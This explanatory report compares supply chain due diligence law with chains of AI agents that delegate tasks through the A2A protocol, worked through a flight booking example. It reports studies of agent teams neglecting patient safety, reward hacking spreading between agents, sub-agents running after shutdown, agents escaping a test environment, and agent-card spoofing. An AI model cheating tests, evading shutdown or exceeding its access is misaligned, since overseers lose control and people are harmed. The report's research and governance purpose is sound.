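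The in-depth assessment is harder to check, because the supervisor would need to know what a proper investigation would have found. A paper search therefore remains a real danger at this stage, and a company can leave a poor one uncorrected for a long time. Omnibus I extended the interval at which companies must review whether their measures work from one year to five. cep expects this change to relieve companies more than any other in the package. The Directive sets no interval for the risk analysis itself, but Schönfelder and Streibelt argue that it still has to be more frequent and advise companies not to wait more than two years.

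The EU rule will reach further down the chain, but it will also cover fewer companies. *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) puts the number covered at 2,907, whereas the German Act alone covers about 5,000. Grabosch argues that due diligence works better when many companies do it, because when fewer are covered, those that remain can no longer assume that their suppliers carry out their own checks. The number of companies also affects *c*. If ten retailers share the investigation of a spinning region, each pays 5,000 euros instead of 50,000, and the threshold falls from 30 percent to 21 percent. A covered retailer could still invite smaller buyers to join, but those buyers would no longer have a legal reason to share the cost.

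## How AI agents delegate work to other agents

Companies also buy services through AI agents, and these agents have begun to form their own supply chains. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, using a booking tool or giving part of the task to another agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents that a task passes through. Agents from different companies can pass tasks to each other through a shared standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A).

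Google launched the A2A protocol in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open technology projects. Version 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already use it in products. Huawei, for example, has made it the standard way for its phone assistant to hand long-running tasks to agents inside apps.

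### How one agent hires another

A typical exchange has four steps, going by a developer's guide to the protocol (Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*):

1. An agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills and explains how to reach it and log in.
2. Another agent reads the card and sends a message describing the job.
3. The receiving agent answers at once or opens a numbered task, which moves through fixed states such as "working", "completed", "failed" and "rejected". It can pause the task to ask for information or permission.
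4. The receiving agent returns the finished work as an "artifact", such as a document or a set of data.

The hiring agent sees the card, the messages, the task's state and the result, but not the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this as a guiding principle called "opaque execution", in which agents cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

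The main reason is that agents from different vendors run on different software, and they can work together more easily if they don't need to know how the others work inside. Vendors probably have a commercial reason too, since one that had to reveal its methods and suppliers might not offer its agent to strangers.

An agent does not have to disclose that it has subcontracted a task, and none of the task's standard fields lists the other agents that worked on it.

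The card is also limited evidence of whether an agent is trustworthy. If a trusted card is unsigned, an attacker can copy it and change only the address, so that tasks go to the attacker's agent. The owner can sign the card so that others can check that nobody has altered it, but Ghumare points out that a valid signature does not show that the organisation behind the card deserves the work.

### A flight to Dhaka

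Suppose the retailer wants to send an employee to Dhaka to visit the garment maker. Its purchasing agent asks a travel vendor's agent for a return flight under 900 euros and passes on the employee's passport details. The vendor's agent asks a price-search agent from another company to find a fare and arrange the ticket. The price-search agent gives the booking to a fourth agent, which neither the retailer nor the vendor has heard of.

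| Agent | Tier | What the retailer can see by default |
|---|---|---|
| Its own purchasing agent | – | Everything the retailer chooses to log |
| Travel vendor's agent | 1 | Card, messages, task state, finished itinerary |
| Price-search agent | 2 | Nothing, not even that it exists |
| Booking agent | 3 | Nothing, unless the ticket happens to name the business behind it |

The vendor deals with the price-search agent, so it can see one step further than the retailer, but it cannot see the booking agent. Even if the retailer learned the price-search agent's address, it could not look up the vendor's task there, because an A2A agent may show callers only the tasks they have a right to see, a rule that protects the vendor's other customers.

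A request for permission from an agent deeper in the chain may reach the retailer. For example, if the only seat left costs 950 euros, the booking agent can set its task to "authorization required" and explain why. The price-search agent and then the vendor's agent can pause their own tasks in the same way until the request reaches a person at the retailer. The protocol supports this but cannot guarantee it, since the vendor's agent might refuse the extra cost or absorb it without asking. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from an open-source project for agent infrastructure, explains that the protocol also does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it.

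Stopping the chain can be difficult too. If the retailer cancels, the vendor's agent will try to stop its task, but the specification does not guarantee that it will succeed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related failure where sub-agents keep running unseen after somebody shuts down the agent that launched them. The booking agent could therefore buy the ticket after the retailer has cancelled the trip.

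If the ticket costs too much, it may be hard to tell whether the vendor's agent left out the price limit or the booking agent ignored it. *RAILS* (2026) discusses a similar chain of agents that books freight within a fee ceiling. It proposes that both agents sign a new obligation at every handover, and that an agent's record reflect its own work as well as whom it hired and on what terms.

### Diffusion of responsibility

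Every agent in the chain could do its own job properly while none of them checks the trip as a whole. The best evidence on this problem comes from teams of agents that work for a single organisation. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams were better at meeting business goals but worse at meeting safety and ethical goals. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why.

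In the main experiment, agents built software that decides whether to treat intensive-care patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and a missed case was fatal. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient.

The software could not stay within the budget without missing at least half the sepsis cases. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14 people (14 × 4,000 + 86 × 500 = 99,000 dollars). The agents had to decide how to weigh the budget against patients' lives.

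The researchers compared a single agent doing the whole job with a manager agent that divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

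The second task was a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, notice that it harmed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, after studies of bystanders who leave it to others to help in an emergency. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours.

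The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them. On the recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The most reliable way to close the gap was to have the manager write down safety requirements for the whole system and also make one coding agent safety lead, with the authority to change any file. Having agents review each other's work or use a group chat did not reliably close it.

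This would be hard to copy in the Dhaka chain, where no agent can inspect or correct another company's work. The study's teams also shared a goal and a workspace. Agents from separate companies share less, so responsibility might be even easier to lose, but the study did not test that.

### How cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied whether agents pick up reward hacking from each other. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. In 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, the agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which only code written to trick it could pass. The instructions forbade such code. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. When working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated.

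Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so they seem to treat acceptance as permission. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to get past the test, which may be why some copied it anyway.

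Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheaters after three rounds from 30 to 12 percent. In the smaller teams, however, most agents ignored a warning once a cheat had been accepted into the record.

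The handover experiment is the most relevant to the Dhaka chain. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent, so the effect had largely disappeared. Agents from different companies likewise exchange messages and results rather than their full working. This limited sharing hides misconduct from the retailer, but it may also slow the spread of misconduct from one company to the next.

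There is less protection inside one company. Suppose the price-search firm runs hundreds of agents with a shared record, and one of them leaves out a compulsory baggage fee to get a fare under 900 euros. If the purchasing agent accepts the fare, all the firm's other agents can see from the record that leaving out the fee worked.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem, and many of the figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. So the risk probably depends a good deal on which models are in the chain, and the retailer does not learn from A2A which ones they are.

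### Making the chain visible

Developers have proposed many ways to trace delegation, but few are in use:

| Tool | What the retailer could learn | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Whether anyone has altered the vendor's card | Part of A2A 1.0, optional |
| Agent badge | Who published the vendor's agent | Released by AGNTCY |
| Traceability extension | Which agents the vendor's agent called, and which agents those called | Published in 2025, optional |
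| Signed delegation record | Who authorised each step, and within what limits | Proposals and prototypes |
| Common audit trail | Who did what, on whose authority | No standard |

**Identity.** An agent badge is a signed credential that anyone can check without knowing the agent's owner. Practice lags far behind such tools. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that a scan of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting agents to tools, found none that checked who was calling.

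**Signed records.** *HDP* (2026) proposes a digital token that starts with a person's authorisation and gains a signed entry each time an agent passes the task on. The booking agent could then check that a person at the retailer had authorised the trip. Without such a record, it cannot tell a genuine instruction from one inserted by an attacker. Prakash's own token chain adds at most 380 bytes per handover, and a computer can verify a chain of five in under a millisecond, so size and verification time are not the obstacles to using these records.

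*Mandato* (2026) proposes signed mandates that state whether an agent may delegate, how many levels deep, and on what terms. Among other requirements, a sub-mandate cannot permit any action that the original mandate does not, and it must keep all of the original's conditions, though it can add more. If the retailer requires a person to confirm every purchase, no agent further down the chain can replace that with automatic approval. With a limit of one level, the vendor's agent could delegate to the price-search agent, but the price-search agent could not delegate to the booking agent.

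AGNTCY argues that permissions should belong to a task rather than to an agent. It cites an OpenAI evaluation in which agents trying to solve a security benchmark escaped their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proves that, in general, nobody can reconstruct which actions belonged to which delegation from audit logs and technical traces alone, even if every company keeps them. It proposes recording the delegation at the moment an agent uses a tool. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler A2A extension that nests each agent's list of calls inside the list of the agent that delegated to it. If the price-search agent does not support the extension, the trace stops there and does not show the booking agent.

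Standards bodies have started work on agent identity and delegation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth, a common system for granting apps limited access to accounts. In June 2026, its OAuth group added agents that act for users to its work. According to *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), itself an IETF draft, several dozen individual drafts now deal with agent identity or delegation. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose adding a record of each delegation to OAuth's access tokens. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) outline how audits could link a user's intent to what agents did. Anyone can submit such a draft, and none of them is a standard yet. In the United States, a centre at the standards agency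 NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that the early proposals largely agree on keeping a record of the whole chain and narrowing authority at each step. Only a few sources share this view, so the survey warns against treating it as a settled consensus. Nobody has yet found a good way to describe a task's limits precisely enough for a machine to enforce and clearly enough for a user to understand. For example, a machine can easily check that a flight costs under 900 euros, but it would struggle to check that the flight is "sensible".

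Signed chains also cover only the authority that somebody passes on. If the price-search agent books through its own account and bills the vendor, it may not need a mandate from the retailer. The record would then end at the price-search agent, even though the employee's passport details went on to the booking agent.

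## How far down a chain of AI agents oversight should reach

In the Dhaka example, the booking agent is three contracts away from the retailer, which doesn't know the agent's name or owner. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that companies that build or use AI can see little beyond the firms they have contracts with, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". The three supply chain laws deal with the same problem for goods, and each suggests a different rule for agents.

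Legislators did not write these laws for AI agents. The three oversight rules below are inferences from the laws, not published proposals, and the costs are invented.

### Three rules and a stolen passport number

Suppose the employee's passport number comes down the chain with the booking, the booking agent keeps it in an unprotected file, and a thief copies it.

Under a rule modelled on the German Act, the retailer would check the vendor's agent every year, but would check agents further down the chain only after an actual indication of a problem. That could be a log entry showing the passport number going to an unexpected address, a security researcher's warning about the booking agent, or a call from the employee about a misused passport. The retailer would probably not check those agents until after the theft.

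The German ministries' view that a company knows what it can readily notice would give the retailer a reason to leave off A2A's optional traceability extension. With the extension on, the retailer's logs may include the booking agent's name. A published warning about that agent would then count as an indication, because the retailer could easily have matched the warning to its logs. Without the extension, the retailer would have no record to match the warning against.

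A rule modelled on the French law would cover agents that the retailer uses regularly. It would cover the vendor's agent if that agent books every trip, but not a booking agent picked for one ticket. On the narrow reading of the French law, the retailer could ignore the booking agent. On Jazottes's reading, the retailer would have to treat the vendor's practice of passing on passport numbers as a risk in the vendor's own activity, and might have discovered before the trip that nobody controlled where the numbers went.

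Under a rule modelled on the EU Directive, the retailer would first scan the kinds of task in the chain, such as comparing fares, handling passports and paying, which it can do without knowing any agent's name. Passports and payments are the obvious risks, so it would then examine the agents that handle them, whatever their tier. It could ask the vendor which agents receive passport numbers and run a test booking with a made-up number. If the retailer examined the right agent, this could expose the careless storage before a real number reached that agent.

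The scan would have little public information to draw on. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an index of 30 agent products in which fewer than 20 percent of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10 percent reported external safety evaluations. The retailer would therefore have to ask developers for information. Many agent developers are small, so this would be harder if legislators copied the Directive's limit on questions to firms with fewer than 5,000 employees.

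To compare costs, suppose the retailer books 1,000 trips a year. The vendor's agent uses four price-search agents, which together use 45 booking agents, and a thorough review of one agent costs 2,000 euros.

| Rule modelled on | Agents the retailer reviews | Yearly cost | When it could find the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Act | The vendor's agent, and others after a warning | 2,000 euros, plus 2,000 per agent reviewed after a warning | Probably after the theft |
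| French law | The vendor's agent and, on a broad reading, two price-search agents in regular use | 2,000 to 6,000 euros | Before the trip, but only if the review covers how the vendor passes on data |
| EU Directive | The ten busiest booking agents, after a scan costing 4,000 euros | 24,000 euros | Before the trip, if the booking agent is one of the ten |
| No limit | All 50 | 100,000 euros | Before the trip |

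If the ten busiest booking agents issue 800 of the 1,000 tickets, the EU rule covers those 800 for about a quarter of the effort of reviewing every agent. It would still miss a new agent that the price-search agent picked on the day.

### When checks are cheap

Those costs are for manual reviews. If a program could check an agent's signed records for 20 euros, the retailer could check all 50 agents for 1,000 euros, less than the cost of one manual review. That would greatly weaken the best argument for a trigger, which is the cost of investigating everybody.

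In the cost model for the spinning mill, looking pays when *sL > R + c/q*. Suppose a booking agent has a 1 percent chance of leaking data (*q*), replacing it costs 1,000 euros (*R*), and exposure of a leak costs the retailer 300,000 euros (*L*). If a manual review costs 2,000 euros (*c*), *c/q* is 200,000 euros, so looking pays only if the chance of a leak being exposed (*s*) is above 67 percent. If an automatic check costs 20 euros, *c/q* is 2,000 euros and the threshold falls to 1 percent.

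Replacing an agent also costs far less than ending bonded labour at a mill, so the retailer has much less reason to avoid free information and is probably not very tempted to leave the traceability extension off.

Records that are easy to keep help only if they reveal the problem. A delegation record can show that the booking agent received the passport number, but not that the number ended up in an open file. If the automatic check reveals only one leak in 20, the threshold rises from 1 to about 14 percent. The real chance of discovering a leak may well be lower than one in 20, because a stolen passport number seldom shows where the thief got it.

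One way to get better information is for each company to check the next. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe how this could work:

1. The vendor's agent monitors the price-search agent.
2. It writes a summary of how that agent performed, signs it cryptographically, and sends it to the retailer with its own progress report.
3. The retailer does not monitor the price-search agent. It judges how well the vendor's agent does so.

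A longer chain repeats these steps at each link. The signature shows who wrote the report, but not whether the report is true. RINA's certificate for the Karachi factory was also genuine, but it didn't show that the factory was safe. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify each company's monitoring. As with factory audits, this raises the question of who pays the certifier.

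### When harm takes seconds

The model assumes that the retailer finds the problem in time. This is reasonable for bonded labour, because a search that succeeds in the second year still spares the workers every later year. A thief needs seconds to copy a passport number, and nobody can take it back. Let *p* be the share of the loss that a check can still prevent. Looking then pays when

*psL > R + c/q*.

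For a check that uses few resources and always finds the problem, the threshold is 1 percent if the check comes before any harm (*p* = 1) and 10 percent if it can prevent only a tenth of the loss (*p* = 0.1). If the number has already gone out and nobody will use the agent again, *p* is zero and checking is never worthwhile.

A warning about a leak therefore usually comes too late for at least one traveller. It can still help later travellers if the chain uses the same booking agent again. If an agent that books 20 trips a year leaks every number, a warning after the tenth trip protects the other ten travellers. If the price-search agent picks a new booking agent for every ticket, the warning protects none of the retailer's employees, though it could protect another company's if the retailer passes it on. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation or a sign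 of suspicious behaviour should automatically cancel its permissions along the whole chain.

For harm like this, the retailer needs its check before the handover. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on tasks that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or making a trade. At set points in the chain, which they call "liability firebreaks", an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. They also want an agent to pass on only the permissions that the next agent needs. To compare fares, the price-search agent needs the dates and the price limit, but not the passport number.

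Asking a person for approval too often would weaken oversight. If an employee had to approve all three handovers on each of 1,000 trips a year, they would get 3,000 requests, or about 12 per working day, and would soon approve them unread. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this "alarm fatigue", and of putting a person into the chain merely to take the blame. If the retailer asked for approval only when a new agent was about to receive passport numbers, the employee would get at most 50 requests a year.

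The retailer could also keep the passport number out of the chain. Airlines often let passengers add passport details after booking, so the employee could give the number directly to the airline. The retailer could do this without knowing about any of the sub-agents. The nearest equivalent in its clothing supply chain is the rush order, which it can also prevent without knowing about the workshop.

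### Where the comparison breaks down

The French test fits AI agents worst, because an agent can choose a new partner for every task. Tomašev and colleagues describe markets in which agents bid for each piece of work. Under French courts' reasoning about tenders, a booking agent could win the retailer's business every day and never come under the rule. Its owner could also publish the same agent under a new name. A regulator that wanted to keep the French idea would do better to count dealings with the company behind the agent, or the number of passports the agent handles.

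The supply chain laws also rely on complaints from people at the supplier. In the Dhaka chain, the victim is the retailer's own employee, who can easily complain to the retailer but does not know which agent lost the number. An agent reports problems only if somebody builds it to. This is possible in principle, and Vaid's experiments showed it with one model. But a report from the booking agent would have to pass through the price-search firm and the vendor, and either might prefer the retailer not to see it.

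Outsiders may not know there is anything to report. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission considers that people who write to someone whose AI agent can read private messages are likely not to know about the agent, or that it could process their data. A German-style trigger for agents would therefore depend on logs, on users who notice something odd, and on third parties such as security researchers. Where nobody keeps logs, it would rarely take effect.

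Unlike dropping a factory, dropping a booking agent seldom threatens anyone's livelihood, so it need not be a last resort. The threat of being dropped would still give the agent's owner a reason to hide problems, just as one-sided contract clauses do for factories.

Confidentiality poses nearly the same problem in supply chains and chains of AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect that an agent, like a garment maker, may not reveal its supplier to its client. They suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agent prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that the booking agent had encrypted the passport number, but not that it had kept no other copy.

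### A stricter rule already in force

When a chain handles personal data, EU law may already require the retailer to know all of it. Article 28 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which has applied since May 2018, distinguishes two roles. The controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The rules for a chain of processors are:

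- The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will protect the data.
- A processor may not bring in another processor without the controller's prior written authorisation. If the authorisation is general, the processor must announce each change so that the controller can object.
- The processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the next firm by contract.
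- If the next firm fails to meet them, the first processor remains fully liable to the controller. The last two rules are in paragraph 4, reproduced in *Article 28 Processor*.

Contractual cascading under the supply chain laws is much weaker, because a supplier does not automatically answer for its own suppliers.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, reads Article 28 strictly. Under its *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), the controller must verify the guarantees whatever the risk, though the risk affects how thorough the check must be. For each sub-processor, the controller needs the name, address, contact person and a description of the processing, as the law firm Freshfields explains. The EDPB also expects processors to give the controller this information without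 being asked and to keep it up to date. This applies to every sub-processor down the chain, according to IAPP's *Controllers, processors and subprocessors in chains*, a summary by an association of privacy professionals.

If the three firms in the Dhaka chain are all processors, the retailer should have had the booking firm's name and address before the passport number reached that firm. The retailer would not have needed a warning sign, a lasting relationship or a ranking of risks to get these details. After the leak, the vendor would be liable to the retailer even if the vendor's own agent had made no mistake.

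Article 28 may not apply to the whole chain, though. A travel vendor that decides for itself how to use travellers' data is itself a controller, so the retailer has no power under Article 28 to approve the vendor's subcontractors. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the guidance expects controllers to review the data flows and work out which role each outside service has. If an agent picks services while it works, somebody has to settle those roles beforehand.

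Speed is another difficulty, because a chance to object makes sense when a vendor changes its hosting company once a year but not when an agent picks a booking agent in seconds. Many data processing contracts already list approved sub-processors. The retailer could similarly let the agents choose freely from such a list and make them pause before using anyone else. This is an inference from Article 28, not something the EDPB has said about agents.

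Article 28 also covers only personal data. If the booking agent ignored the price limit or bought a ticket after the retailer had cancelled the trip, the retailer would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. The EDPB's opinion shows what regulators expect, but not whether companies with long chains of processors meet those expectations.

### Suppliers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a narrower rule for suppliers of components to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 25(4), the company that provides such a system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence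 are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Office may recommend voluntary model contract terms.

None of this applies yet. The rule was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed it. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment;
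- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

The main reason was that technical standards arrived late. Only one of the harmonised standards had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated that month). The amending law also made breaches of Article 25(4) punishable by fines, which under the Act can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

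Booking flights is not one of the high-risk uses, so the rule would not help with the passport number. If the retailer bought an agent that ranks job applicants, the rule would apply, and the agent's provider would need written agreements with the companies that supply its model and the tool that reads applicants' CVs. Article 25 does not expressly require those suppliers to make similar agreements with their own suppliers. On that reading, it covers only direct suppliers, whereas Article 28 of the data protection regulation covers every company down the chain that processes the data on the customer's behalf.

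*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), an analysis by the think tank CERRE, points out that real AI value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act. For example, if an agent finds a new tool while it works, its provider can hardly have signed an agreement with the tool's supplier beforehand, unless the provider restricts the agent to a list of tools.

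### Who should answer for a sub-agent

Published views differ on who should be responsible when a sub-agent causes harm. Tomašev and colleagues would make every agent accountable for the whole task it accepted, including its subcontractors' work. If the booking agent loses the passport number, the retailer would hold the vendor liable, the vendor would hold the price-search firm liable, and that firm would hold the booking firm liable. Article 28 of the GDPR sets a similar rule for data processors.

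*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever can refuse a job is responsible for accepting it, and that an agent's owner has "the ultimate responsibility for its agents". On this view, each of the three firms would be responsible for its own agent's decision to pass on the number or store it badly.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) would place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. An agent's provider would be responsible for privacy breaches, actions outside the agent's instructions and missing logs, while the user would be responsible for giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. In the passport case, this suggests that the booking firm is responsible, because only it could have protected the file.

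*Governing AI Agents* (2025) asks whether AI agents should be allowed to appoint subagents, and whether a subagent should have to disclose information only to the agent that appointed it or also to the principal, the person at the top of the chain. It draws on the common law of agency, which US and English lawyers have applied to similar questions about human agents for centuries. Under that law, an agent generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

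These views are compatible. The vendor could compensate the retailer first and then recover the money down the chain, so the booking firm pays in the end. This would suit the retailer, which has a contract with the vendor and may never find the booking firm. It would also give the vendor a reason to choose its partners carefully, whereas making only the booking firm liable would not. The agent records that *RAILS* proposes would add another incentive.

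Naming one responsible company might also reduce diffusion of responsibility, as appointing a safety lead did in the sepsis experiments. When the agents belong to different companies, the closest equivalent is a vendor that is liable for the whole trip, though that vendor cannot inspect or correct the booking agent's work. Nobody appears to have tested whether liability has a similar effect on chains of agents.

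Contracts alone may not produce this result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicts that providers will resist making promises about what their agents will do, because unwanted autonomous actions are hard to predict. It suggests extending regulation to the companies in the supply chain that can reduce risks outside the user's control. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that many duties already exist but are scattered across laws and roles, and that audit trails are not enough unless they connect to responsibilities within organisations. With a complete log of the Dhaka chain, the retailer could see where the passport number went, but someone would still have to be responsible for reading the log before the next trip.

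The vendor must also be able to pay damages. A small travel firm could accept liability for everything its agent's partners do and go bankrupt after one large leak. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before they can be certified. An insurer would want to know which agents handle customers' passports, and could charge the vendor more for not knowing.
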